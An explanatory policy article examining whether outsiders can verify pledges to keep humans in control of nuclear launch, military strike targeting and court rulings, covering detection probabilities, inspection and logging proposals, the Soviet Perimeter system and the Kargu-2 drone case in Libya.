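# Can outsiders check pledges to keep humans in nuclear, targeting and court decisions?

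## What the pledges promise and what an outsider could check

A human-control pledge is a public promise, binding or not, that a person rather than a machine will make a specified kind of decision. Governments, armed forces and courts have made such pledges as they have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and draft legal documents. Much of the debate is about how much human involvement is enough. Whether outsiders could detect a broken pledge is a separate question, and the answer differs sharply between fields.

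In the best-known nuclear pledge, made in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping assured each other of the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On targeting, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told the public in a March 2026 video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported his promise while the bombing of Iran was still under way. In December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada promised litigants and the public that it would not use AI to make its judgments or orders without first consulting the public.

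An outsider is anyone who does not run the decision process, such as a rival state, a legislature, a litigant, a journalist, a supplier or a victim. Many outsiders are on the same side as whoever made the pledge. For example, when officers approve strikes, a senator who votes on the Pentagon's budget is an outsider, and so is the company that sold the officers their software.

Observability is how likely an outsider is to find out that someone has broken a pledge, and how soon. Detection probability is a narrower quantity, the chance that outsiders discover one violation or one period of violation. The definition includes periods because some violations are continuous. A government that gave a computer launch authority for a year would be breaking its pledge all year, even if the computer never launched anything.

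Verification means agreed procedures for checking compliance, as distinct from spying, leaks or guesswork. Compliance can be observable without such procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because its parties assumed they could see each other's battleships under construction. Self-inspection gives outsiders little assurance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) criticizes current AI commitments for relying on self-verification and calls for checks by several parties where the use is military.

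Temptation is what a party would gain by breaking its pledge if nobody noticed, minus what it would lose by doing so. In targeting, the gain is mostly time. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for five minutes would take 83 hours of officers' time. A commander has to weigh the time saved by skipping these reviews against the strikes that a careful officer would have stopped. Temptation can also be negative. A government that thinks an automated launch system would be more likely to start a war by accident than to deter one loses nothing by pledging not to use it.

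Several pledges are also too vague to check. After Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even an intelligence service with perfect sources inside the other army would have to decide which operations are major and whether an officer who watched a screen was involved. US policy on autonomous weapons is similarly vague. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) paraphrases it as requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

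### Four things an outsider might confirm

Suppose a court promises that a judge will decide every bail application, and it also uses software to draft the decisions. An outsider checking whether the court keeps its promise could be trying to confirm any of four things.

**That a rule exists.** The outsider reads the court's published policy. This takes a few minutes and nobody's permission.

The court says that **its procedure has a place for a person**: each draft goes into a judge's queue, and nothing is released until the judge presses a button. To confirm this, the outsider needs a demonstration from the court, or an account from a clerk or the software company. The published policy is no help, because a court can adopt a rule and never build the queue. Even a demonstration shows only the procedure in use that day, which may be different a month later.

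A pledge may promise that a person acted on a given occasion. For example, a court may have refused bail to a defendant on 4 May under a particular judge's name. An outsider who knows how the queue works still can't tell whether the judge pressed the button that day. The outsider also needs the log entry for the case and some reason to trust it, since a clerk may have been using the judge's password.

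Even an accurate log would not show **that the person's judgment affected the result**. In this case, the log shows that the judge approved the draft nine seconds after it arrived. She may have studied the file the night before and found that the draft matched her own view, or she may have approved it unread. The log entry and the refusal would be the same either way. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what she would have done with a bad draft, and the record of 4 May doesn't contain one.

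Patterns over many cases help a little with that last problem. If a judge approves 98 out of 100 drafts, the software may be good or the judge may not be reading them, and the approval rate alone can't show which. A better test would be to add drafts with planted errors to the queue and count how many the judge signs, but only the court, or an inspector it lets in, can do that.

Each step therefore requires a more private kind of evidence: a public text, then the design of a system, then the record of one event, then a fact about what a person would have done in other circumstances. The pledges differ in how much of this evidence they require. Outsiders can confirm that the Biden–Xi statement exists, but they can check little beyond its wording. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions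 and no active talks on enforcing the principle. Cooper's promise requires much more evidence. If humans "make final decisions", then a person acted, and that person's judgment counted, on every one of several thousand strikes.

Military writers worry most that a person can be part of a procedure without their judgment affecting the outcome. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a person's presence somewhere in the chain does not by itself preserve human authority, and lists four properties that would. Staff must be able to reject the software's output without breaking the workflow, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Doubtful or high-stakes cases must go automatically to a more senior reviewer, and no output may set off an attack directly. These demands are sensible, and an inspector could check a design for all four. They give an officer the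 chance to exercise judgment, but don't ensure that the officer will take it at three in the morning with forty targets waiting. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier work suggesting that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful.

Better records would help to show that a person acted on a given occasion. The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require autonomous and AI-enabled systems to record target-selection data and logic, with a central repository for failures and near misses. The records would belong to the Pentagon, and Congress might get to see them, but outsiders such as an Iranian family or a Chinese general would not.

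### Before the decision and after it

An outsider can examine a system before anyone uses it to learn what it is able to do. After a decision, an outsider can also use records or wreckage to work out whether a person made it, which is called after-the-fact verification. An inspector who finds that a drone cannot fire without a signal from its operator knows this will be true of every future flight as long as the drone stays in that condition, but doesn't know whether the operator will think before sending the signal. An investigator who has the log of one strike learns only about that strike, and too late to protect the people it hit.

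The most detailed proposals are for inspecting systems beforehand. A report on AI verification from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, focuses on checking whether a machine such as a military drone contains any AI and, if so, which functions that AI could control. One of its ideas is to identify the subsystems that AI must not control, such as the one that releases weapons, and inspect only those, which would reduce how much inspectors have to read and how much the owner has to reveal. Another is to look for AI chips and trace what they connect to.

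Software is hard to inspect this way. CNAS observes that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one from the outside, and if the forbidden capability lies in the code, a state can install an update as soon as the inspectors leave. CSET proposes two remedies. Inspectors could keep a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short string that changes if the code does, and check it against the code later. Or they could attach a monitor that detects changes in the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs. CSET says both ideas need more research before anyone can call them practical.

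*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a stronger check, which is to fit AI chips with secure hardware that could prove to another state what kind of decision-making a drone uses. If the hardware only reports, its owner can stop the reporting and break the commitment at any time, though the arrangement may last as long as both sides want it and each can respond in kind to a breach. Hardware that enforced a rule would limit what its owner could do later, but the owner would have to accept foreign restrictions on its own weapons in wartime.

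Inspection can also harm the inspected state, because access that proves compliance can reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an adversary. This is known as the transparency–security trade-off. States have sometimes avoided it by limiting something visible instead of the thing that worried them. CNAS gives the example of Cold War treaties that restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. By the same logic, states that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all armed small drones. This approach works badly for a human-control pledge, whose purpose is to let a state keep the weapon and use it under human direction.

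Any check, early or late, can raise a false alarm by finding that a machine made a decision that a person made, or it can miss a decision that a machine made. Making a test more sensitive reduces missed violations but adds false alarms, and when violations are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags. If software decided 100 of 10,000 rulings, a test that caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest rulings would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so fewer than one in six accusations would be true. A test that required stronger evidence might catch half the violations and wrongly flag one honest ruling in a thousand. It would produce 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so most of its accusations would be right, but it would miss the other 50 violations.

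The harm each mistake does depends on the field. A false alarm about a ruling wastes an appeal court's time, while one about a rival's nuclear command system could persuade a government to drop its own restraint. The people with most reason to check are also seldom neutral. Someone who has just lost a case, for example, has an interest in finding that a machine decided it.

### Why the number of decisions matters

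Even a small chance of discovery adds up if the promiser breaks the pledge often enough. Let *p* be the detection probability for one violation and *n* the number of violations. One violation escapes notice with probability 1 − *p*. If discoveries are independent of one another, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If outsiders discover each violation with probability *p* = 0.001, their chance of discovering at least one is about 63% with 1,000 violations and over 99.9% with 10,000. With no violations, the chance is zero whatever the value of *p*.

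No government issues nuclear launch orders in peacetime, so outsiders have no orders to examine. Decades without a machine-made launch don't show that a state is keeping its pledge, because a state that had secretly put a computer in charge of its missiles would have the same record. An outsider could therefore check only how a state has set up its launch system before it is used, and CNAS judges that a rival would probably be unable to observe limits on the role of AI in nuclear command and control.

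Strikes and rulings are far more numerous. DefenseScoop reported that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war. Courts in a large country issue millions of rulings a year. But *n* counts only violations, and most decisions may comply with the pledge, so large numbers expose frequent cheating much better than occasional lapses. If American forces had skipped the human decision in one of every hundred strikes in Iran, they would have committed 55 violations, and with *p* at 0.001 the chance that outsiders discovered any of them would be about 5%. If they had skipped it every time, the chance would be 99.6%.

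They also affect how soon the first discovery comes. At the same *p*, the chance of at least one discovery reaches 50% after 693 violations. A force that broke its pledge on every strike, at the pace of the Iran campaign, would reach that number in two days. A judge who let software decide two rulings a week would take more than six years.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that violations are discovered independently of one another, but the same secrecy often hides many violations at once. Suppose there is an even chance that outsiders will never discover any of a program's violations, and an even chance that they will discover each one with probability *p* = 0.002. The average detection probability is still 0.001. With enough violations, the simple formula makes at least one discovery nearly certain, but here the chance can never rise above 50%. Classified strike records, which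 are all on one network and under one set of secrecy rules, look more like this case than rulings from hundreds of separate courtrooms do.

Outsiders who find one violation may still miss most of the others. If there are 10,000 violations and the probability of detecting each one, *p*, is 0.001, outsiders should expect to find about ten. The first discovery may prompt people to check older cases, which makes those violations more likely to be found, but only where the older records are open to them.

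Checking more decisions also produces more false alarms. If an honest ruling has one chance in a thousand of looking machine-made, 10,000 honest rulings will almost certainly lead to at least one false accusation. A large number of decisions therefore helps an outsider only if violations leave evidence that honest work rarely does. A ruling that quotes a nonexistent case comes close to such evidence, and lawyers' complaints about errors of this general kind led two US federal judges to withdraw orders in 2025. A bomb crater provides no similar evidence because it looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target.

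Numbers are also of little use if nobody checks them. The losing party in a court case has a motive to read the ruling closely, a lawyer trained to do so and the full text. Survivors of an air strike have at least as strong a motive to examine the targeting decision, but almost no access to it.

| Field | Number of occasions | What is public | Who has a motive to look | What access they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
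| Nuclear launch | None in peacetime | The wording of the pledge; little about procedures | Rival states; the country's own legislature | Satellites, intercepts and spies for rivals; some secret briefings for legislators |
| Military strikes | Thousands in a campaign | Strike totals, selected videos, visible damage | Victims, journalists, legislators, rival states, some suppliers | The site and the wreckage; leaks; official records only if the military hands them over |
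| Court rulings | Millions a year in a large country | Many rulings, with their reasons and citations; not the drafts | The losing party and its lawyers | The ruling, the case file and usually a right of appeal; not the judge's drafts or software logs |

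## Nuclear launch: the pledges since 2022 and the Soviet Perimeter system

Outsiders have no launches to examine, so they can judge a nuclear pledge only by its wording and by what they can learn about the launch system. Some governments promise only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while others also promise human control over the actions that inform or carry out that decision.

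### What each government has promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they told the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. Actions that inform a decision help the leader make it, such as an officer judging whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile, while actions that execute it help turn the leader's order into a launch. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used nearly the same wording for the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Neither document lists the critical actions, so each government can decide for itself whether, for example, filtering satellite signals with software is one of them.

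Biden and Xi promised less in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement would allow a computer to identify an attack, recommend a response and transmit the order, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

A month later, in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It also said that AI should not weaken the safeguard of validating communications from command authorities. The section does not similarly protect the work of informing the President.

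In its white paper of November 2025, China calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. A person can be responsible for a decision that a machine made, so this is a weaker promise about who decides than Xi's earlier one. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This might include decisions to move weapons or put them on alert, but he didn't mention the advice behind them. Pakistan has endorsed the principle and urged others to adopt it. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

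The American and Russian reports to the 2026 NPT Review Conference are the latest of these texts. The Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the President's decisions, but dropped the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 text required a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the 2026 text. The change may be only editorial. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't resolve this, because it concerns an operator who selects and authorizes targets. It doesn't specify what a person in the loop of a warning system has to do.

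Russia reported that people have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by its highest leaders. The sentence does not specify which decisions or actions this covers.

| Date | Pledge | Decision to use weapons | Actions that inform it | Actions that carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, British and French working paper | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" |
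| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | Yes, by the President | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Yes | No | No |
| December 2024 | US defense act, section 1638 | Takes it for granted that the President decides | No | Yes |
| November 2025 | China's white paper | "Ultimate responsibility" only | No | Human control of "relevant weapons systems" |
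| February 2026 | India's statement | Yes | No | No |
| 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | Yes, by the President | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why states that had made the promise voted against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked all nuclear-armed states for a common version of these promises. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to tell other governments, voluntarily and without compromising national security, how they put such policies into practice. The resolution isn't legally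 binding and doesn't provide for inspections. Mexico, which drafted it, assured other delegations that it set up no new mechanism or process.

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

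On 31 October, after the same text had come before the Assembly's disarmament committee, a French diplomat explained the Western votes. Speaking also for Britain and the United States, the diplomat objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) then repeats the three governments' promise of August 2022 almost word for word.

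The objection is a weak reason for rejecting the demand itself. The resolution allows AI in nuclear command systems, and its preamble mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament. Australia and Switzerland also wanted the text to say more about AI's benefits, but both voted in favor. The three governments may also have objected because the resolution covers entire command systems, whereas their own pledge covers only critical actions, and because it asks them to explain how they keep people in control, which they have never promised to do. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

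Russia's objection had more to do with checking. Its delegate said that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate called the resolution premature and wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia had not then made a specifically nuclear pledge like the Western one. It had told the UN that human control of AI-equipped weapons was an important constraint, but had opposed putting undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Russia made its own nuclear statement in 2026, but the phrase it used, "decisive role", is no better defined than the terms it had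 opposed.

Several other governments found the text too thin or too one-sided. Pakistan complained that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose about them, RSIS reports. Switzerland said that the text neglected the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and did not explain the follow-up work in enough detail, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which still did not support the text.

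The committee also voted that autumn on a proposed group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. Russia opposed it, arguing that states should negotiate an agreement before designing checks on it. The United States voted against it because of the cost. France supported it, so not every state that opposed resolution 80/23 also opposed work on verification.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the 2026 session. Outside the Assembly, at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

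### What an outsider could see at each step of a launch

A launch would have seven steps: warning, assessment, advice, decision, authentication, transmission and execution. Software could take over a person's work at any of them. States watch one another using national technical means, which are satellites, intercepts and other tools that don't require the observed country's help. These tools reveal much more about some steps than others.

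**Warning** begins with infrared satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars that then track the missiles. Rivals can see much of this equipment. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. But satellite photographs can't show what software processes a radar's signals.

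Outsiders sometimes learn more from accidents. In November 1979 a training program caused American warning computers to show a huge Soviet attack that wasn't happening. Newspapers reported the error, and within a week Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled an attack by American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The public did not learn of his role until the 1990s.

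At the **assessment** step, officers decide whether the warning is real. Software could make that decision and an officer could read it out, so an intelligence service that intercepted the conversation would hear a human voice whether or not a person had decided. Exercises offer a better test, because a rival can time the interval between a simulated warning and the movement of bombers or mobile launchers. If the interval is too short for people to have conferred, automation is a likely explanation. A longer interval is little evidence that people decided, since software can be programmed to wait.

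Military staff then give the leader **advice** about the available responses. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports concern at a UN forum that AI in defense systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options. In the United States, budget requests and testimony give outsiders some idea of what planning software the military is buying. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said publicly in 2024 that AI would support nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Congress can question such officers and withhold money. China and Russia publish much less. The differences between the pledges matter a great deal at this step because a program that chose which three options the President saw could break the August 2022 promise without contradicting the Biden–Xi statement.

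Law and custom show who is supposed to decide whether to launch. The American President alone can order a nuclear strike, and an aide carries the plans in a satchel. Russia's leaders have a similar briefcase, and Boris Yeltsin announced in January 1995 that he had used his for the first time after a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm. The briefcase is good evidence that a person can give the order, but it doesn't rule out a second way to launch the missiles without that person's order.

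**Authentication** means checking that an order is genuine, usually with codes. An adversary who understood the codes might forge or block an order, so governments keep this step very secret. Former insiders have been the main public source, and their accounts can be late and disputed. Bruce Blair, a nuclear scholar and former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the code for unlocking them had been eight zeros until 1977, but the US Air Force denied it.

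Transmission is easier to notice. Anyone with a shortwave radio can hear some of the American military's emergency messages, which operators read out as strings of letters and numbers. Listeners can count the messages and look for unusual activity, but they can't decode them or tell whether an officer or a computer composed them.

At the last step, **execution**, crews or machines fire the missiles. Satellites can observe test launches and the movement of mobile launchers, and former crew members can describe their training. But having a crew doesn't prove that a missile needs one. Blair reported that the Soviet General Staff could launch silo-based missiles remotely, bypassing the local crews.

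Satellites and intercepts are therefore most useful where there is equipment to photograph or a signal to record. The pledges mostly concern assessment, advice and the decision itself, and to learn about these steps, outsiders depend on people who have worked inside the system.

### Inspection and the case for talking instead

Invited inspectors would see more than a satellite does, but Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, argued in 2025 that limits on AI in nuclear systems would be daunting to verify even with intrusive inspections.

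The structure of these systems supports Lin's conclusion. American nuclear command and control includes more than 200 separate systems, and a prohibited function could be in any of them or spread over several. Inspectors who examined every system would still see only the peacetime arrangement, and a government might plan to switch on automation only in a crisis. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know the war plans as well as the code, and few governments would show either to a rival. The transparency–security trade-off is especially severe here because the same access could help an enemy prevent retaliation.

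Supporters of nuclear pledges often concede that the pledges cannot be verified. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the major powers affirm human control over nuclear use. It accepted that such commitments would not be verifiable but argued that they could still be stabilizing. A state that fears its rival has automated may feel pressure to do the same, and neither state has that reason to automate if both are confident that the other has refrained. The argument assumes that a statement can create some confidence without a check, which is more plausible when the state that would adopt automation already considers it dangerous. One reason it might, according to RSIS, is that there is little real data on which to train AI for nuclear command, so a system that performs well in simulations could fail in an actual crisis.

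Under other proposals, governments would exchange more detailed statements of their doctrine, including which steps require a person, how many people must agree and what happens if communications fail. No outsider could confirm the whole account, but it would be easier to disprove than a slogan because one defector or one odd exercise might contradict it. If Russia told the United States that two officers had to approve every launch from a certain command post, a former officer who had served there alone could expose the lie. That officer could not disprove Russia's actual phrase, "decisive role", because it is too vague.

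States could also adopt **confidence-building measures**, which are voluntary or agreed steps to reduce suspicion and the risk of accidents. For example, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Each can partly check the other's compliance by comparing the notices with what its own sensors detect. A newer idea is the failsafe review, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that an error, a cyberattack or an unauthorized person could cause a launch. Congress required one in the defense act for fiscal 2022. Other countries could learn that the review had taken place, but not whether it was thorough or what the government fixed.

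In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly called for measures of this kind but did not choose any. RSIS considers the continuing discussion the resolution's main achievement because it gives states a place to work out what "control" and "oversight" mean. Agreeing on definitions would meet part of Russia's objection but not Lin's, because two governments can agree on a definition and still be unable to check whether the other has kept to it. The United States and Russia had this problem with their 1994 promise not to aim missiles at each other.

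### Perimeter

Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built before these pledges, is a test case for many of these ideas. Also known as the Dead Hand, it was a way to order nuclear retaliation if an American attack destroyed the leadership in Moscow. Soviet leaders worried that missiles from nearby submarines, and later from West Germany, could reach them within minutes. Without a backup, they might have had to launch on the first warning or risk losing the chance to respond.

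The fullest public accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, and the American journalist David Hoffman, whose history *The Dead Hand* appeared in 2009. They say Perimeter was normally inactive. Senior leaders would switch it on during a crisis, giving advance permission for a launch under certain conditions. The system then checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked and monitored sensors for the light, radiation, shock and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

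If explosions had occurred and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

On this account, leaders activated the system and officers in the bunker launched the command rockets. It is hard to tell how much discretion the officers had. They might have been free to refuse, perhaps because they suspected a faulty sensor, or they might have been under orders to launch as soon as the conditions were met, whatever their own judgment. Either arrangement could arguably satisfy a promise of "human control over the decision", since leaders had made a conditional decision in advance.

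Outsiders took years to learn any of this. The Soviet government ordered work on Perimeter in 1974, and engineers began flight tests of the command rocket in 1979. In a full test in November 1984, a command rocket flew from one site and its signal launched a long-range missile at another. The system went on duty in January 1985. American sensors could detect such flights, but detecting two rockets would not have shown why the second one took off. Nor would the command rocket itself have shown whether humans controlled the system, because the United States had put radio transmitters on some of its own Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, and human crews controlled those.

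Blair learned about Perimeter by interviewing people who knew the Soviet system, and he disclosed it publicly in the *New York Times* in October 1993. By then it had been on duty for almost nine years, and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Yarynich replied in the same newspaper a few months later, emphasizing the human safeguards, and published a book with more technical detail in 2003. A Russian commander, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Knowledge of the system remained patchy even among Americans with high clearances. When a *Wired* reporter described it to James Woolsey in 2009, the former CIA director said he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than that. Intelligence agencies may have known more than Woolsey was willing to discuss.

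The delay before Perimeter came to light is weak evidence of how likely outsiders are to detect such a system in a given year. A 7% yearly chance would give them roughly an even chance of finding it within nine years, but a single case can't establish that rate. Perimeter also came to light after the Soviet collapse had made officers much freer to talk, so the yearly chance before 1991 may have been far lower. The case is known only because someone disclosed it, and any similar system that has stayed secret is missing from the record.

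The main dispute is still over automation. In interviews for a Pentagon-funded study in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the Soviet missile forces, described a system that could launch command rockets automatically after its sensors detected an attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said engineers had designed a fully automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that people made the final launch decision. These men had far better access than any foreign inspector is likely to get, yet their accounts conflict on whether a person had to make that decision, the fact that matters most to a human-control pledge. Some of the conflict may come from different versions of the system, or from loose use of the name Dead Hand. Yarynich's account is more detailed, and most later writers follow it. Outsiders also don't know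 how far Russia has modernized Perimeter since, or what its officers are allowed to do today.

### Why a state might advertise automation

Moscow's silence about Perimeter is puzzling, because a retaliation system can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Yarynich's explanation was that Perimeter also restrained Soviet leaders, a purpose that didn't require the Americans to know about it. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true.

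A government that wanted to coerce others would have the opposite interest. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, in work published in August 2026, argue that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible. Carrying out a nuclear threat may be suicidal, so the other side has reason to expect the leader to back down. A leader who has handed the launch to a machine may no longer be able to. The argument extends the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, in which a party gains by visibly giving up its freedom to choose.

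Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, registering their predictions in advance. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, while others read a threat that was ambiguous or left the launch to people. Automating the threat could make it more credible and make participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because automation also makes an accidental war more likely.

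Including serving politicians makes the evidence more relevant than a survey of the public alone would be. But answering questions about an imaginary crisis is very different from managing a real one, with intelligence briefings and allies to consult. Respondents also had little reason to doubt that the automated system in the scenario existed, whereas a real government would wonder whether Russia was bluffing or had kept a hidden way to switch it off. A state that wants rivals to believe it has removed people from a launch system faces the same difficulty as one that wants to prove it has kept them in, because neither can easily show how the system works.

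In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, tried the threat by alluding to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Trump. Trump announced in response that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. The two men were trading insults, so this was not a real test of coercion, and Medvedev did not say that anyone had switched Perimeter on.

The possibility of such threats complicates the incentive to cheat. Temptation includes only what a state would gain from an unnoticed violation, but a state that automated its launch system to coerce others would gain only if they noticed. It would have to announce the violation, and outsiders would then need to check whether the announcement was true.

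## Armed drones: telling a human decision from a software setting

Drones give outsiders much more to examine than nuclear launch systems do. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Armies use them daily in front of witnesses, and many crash where an enemy can collect the pieces. But witnesses and wreckage seldom show whether a person chose the target, because the same drone can often attack with or without a human decision.

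### One drone, two ways to attack

In a remotely controlled attack, the drone sends video to an operator, who picks a target and sends a command to fire. In an autonomous attack, a computer on board searches the video for the kinds of target it is programmed to find, picks one and fires. Both need the same airframe, camera and warhead. Many remotely controlled drones also carry much of the software needed for an autonomous attack, because it can outline vehicles on the operator's screen or steer the drone through its final dive after the operator has chosen a target.

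In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets, then waits for a human to say "go". They wrote that making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

Militaries are strongly tempted to let drones attack without a human decision. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a human decision adds seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of thought. Against an equally capable enemy, that may be long enough to lose the target or the drone. An autonomous drone can also keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its link to the operator.

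A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, because about 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon. Without a ban, inspectors would have to read the software to check whether a human decides each attack. Armed forces would consider that far too intrusive, and the owner could still change the software after the inspectors left.

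Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two ways to deal with such software changes. A device on the drone could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then convince a rival that the owner was cheating. Alternatively, the manufacturer could put the approved code in read-only memory or a purpose-built chip, so that changing the code would require changing the hardware. The owner would then find it harder to correct faults or respond to new jamming, which would be a serious disadvantage in a war where both sides keep adapting.

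Outsiders might still detect large programs. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a state would struggle to hide the extensive testing that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need. That remains plausible for a swarm meant to sink warships, but it is less convincing for small, simple weapons because, as Kallenborn notes, hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

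The best-known accusation that a drone attacked autonomously concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes.

In 2020, forces of Libya's government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

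The passage is less definite than the reports from several news outlets, which concluded that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and "programmed to" describes what the Kargu-2 could do, not necessarily how anyone used it. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. The passage mentions "significant casualties" only once, in reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense systems, and the panel credited the defeat of those systems to ordinary combat drones and autonomous weapons together.

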